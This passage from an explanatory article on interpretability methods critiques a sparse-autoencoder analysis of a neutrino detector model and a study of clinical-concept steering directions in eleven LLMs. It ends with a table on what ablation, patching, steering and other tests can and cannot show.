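*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) follows many of these rules. The IceCube detector uses light sensors buried in Antarctic ice to record the flashes that neutrinos produce. The model in the study summarises each event as 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses only these numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from. A backup elsewhere in the model therefore can't hide the effect of editing them.

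They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the summaries, and used separate sets of simulated events to find candidates, test them and intervene. They also fixed their thresholds before each held-out test. Every feature had to pass three stages:

1. For association, the feature's value had to separate two kinds of event. One feature was higher for a clean event than for a noisy one in 91% of random pairs.
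2. For selectivity, it had to keep separating them after the researchers matched events on brightness, number of light pulses and direction. In the strictest comparison, the figure for the same feature fell to 79%, which was still high enough.
3. For causal relevance, removing the feature had to change the output by a minimum amount and by more than removing 20 control features with similar activity.

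The "bright-clean" feature failed the third stage for the direction head. Removing it increased the error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls. Removing a family of 194 related features changed the error by only −0.02°. For comparison, replacing the entire summary with its average changed the estimated direction by 56°.

A result like this could mean that the removal test is too weak to detect anything. To check, the researchers trained a second head on the same summaries to predict the error in the direction estimate. Removing the bright-clean feature raised the logarithm of the predicted error by 0.31, enough to turn a predicted error of 9° into about 12.6°, and far more than the controls did. The effect appeared with all four dictionaries they trained. The feature therefore affects one output but not the other, so the claim that "the model uses" it would be too vague.

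Another feature had the opposite problem. Its average value rose with brightness, but its value on a single event hardly distinguished bright from dim, so it failed the selectivity stage. Yet removing it raised the direction error by 15° on bright, clean events, and increasing it also did harm. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues think it keeps the summary in its normal range rather than indicating brightness, much like the permissive role that Otchy and colleagues found for a region of the songbird brain. Someone who looked only at correlations and effects would probably have named it "brightness".

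Not every result was so stable. The main dictionary's feature for noisy events affected the second head, but its counterparts in two other dictionaries had less than the minimum effect, and the fourth dictionary had no counterpart.

### Clinical concepts in eleven models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for directions that represent 17 chapters, the broad disease groups in a classification that hospitals use for billing. For each chapter, they compared feature values between hospital notes inside and outside it and combined the differences into one direction. They then added the direction for a note's true chapter while asking each model to choose the note's chapter from 17 lettered options. They selected the best layer and strength on half the notes and measured the effect on the other half, so this selection is unlikely to explain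 their results.

In five Qwen models, steering raised the probability of the right letter by 0.041 to 0.078. In six Gemma models the increase was only 0.001 to 0.019, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero. The paper concludes that all 11 models use these directions causally, a stronger claim than the Gemma results justify.

The study describes four controls, each aimed at a different mistake:

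- The permuted-label control shuffles the chapters among the notes and repeats the whole discovery procedure. If the new directions steered equally well, the procedure would be responsible rather than the diagnoses. This is an excellent control, but the paper reports no result for it.
- The wrong-chapter control adds the direction for a different disease group. The paper gives its result only for a separate task, in which three models wrote a diagnosis in their own words. The wrong direction did worse there than a random one, while the right direction added between 1.1 and 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred notes.
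- The random-direction control adds a random vector of the same length. In one small Gemma model, the right direction raised the probability by 0.006 and random ones lowered it by 0.035. The paper reports the difference, 0.041, as the effect specific to the chapter, but most of it is the harm done by random directions. Two other Gemma models showed no advantage over random directions.
- The unembedding control adds the direction that most directly raises the score of the right letter. This did not reproduce the effect, so the chapter directions are probably not just a way of favouring a letter.

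The printed prompt also pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong codes. For example, it lists circulatory diseases under 460–519, the codes for respiratory diseases. These errors make it harder to tell which concept some of the letters stood for.

In another part of the study, a surgeon and a medical student compared pairs of replies to orthopaedic questions without knowing how the researchers had prompted the model. Before seeing any ratings, Vaidyanathan and colleagues predicted that the raters would prefer the reply during which the relevant direction was more active. They were right in 56% of the judgments that weren't ties, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.13). They emphasise their 76% accuracy in the quarter of judgments with the largest differences in activation. The analysis plan they describe includes a breakdown by type of comparison and by model, but not by the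 size of the difference. The 76% is a good reason to run a new study, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if they had predicted the result for large differences in advance.

### Matching tests to claims

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a claim about mechanism concerns what the unmodified model computes. If a feature fails a check of whether the network uses its pathway on ordinary inputs, the claim should be weakened, even when the feature's label and the steering or patching results look right.

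| Test | Claim that a success supports | How it most often misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or activating texts | The activations carry information about the concept | The network doesn't use the information, or another property always accompanies the concept |
| Ablation | The output depends on the component for these inputs | The replacement value disrupts later layers, or a backup hides the dependence |
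| Patching | The component's value carries what differs between the two inputs | The patch activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave dormant |
| Steering | Moving along the direction changes the output | The network never varies along that direction by itself |
| Hard negatives | The name fits better than the alternatives tested | Nobody thought of the right alternative |
| Proportional effects | One shared cause could explain several outputs | Many small causes produce the same proportions |
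| Retrained dictionaries | The feature doesn't depend on one training run | A feature that reappears every time may still be one that the network doesn't use |
| Agreement between methods | The finding doesn't depend on one method | The methods share an assumption that is false |
| Anytime-valid interval | The average score holds for the stated inputs and interventions | The score doesn't measure the mechanism, or the researcher screened many components without a correction |
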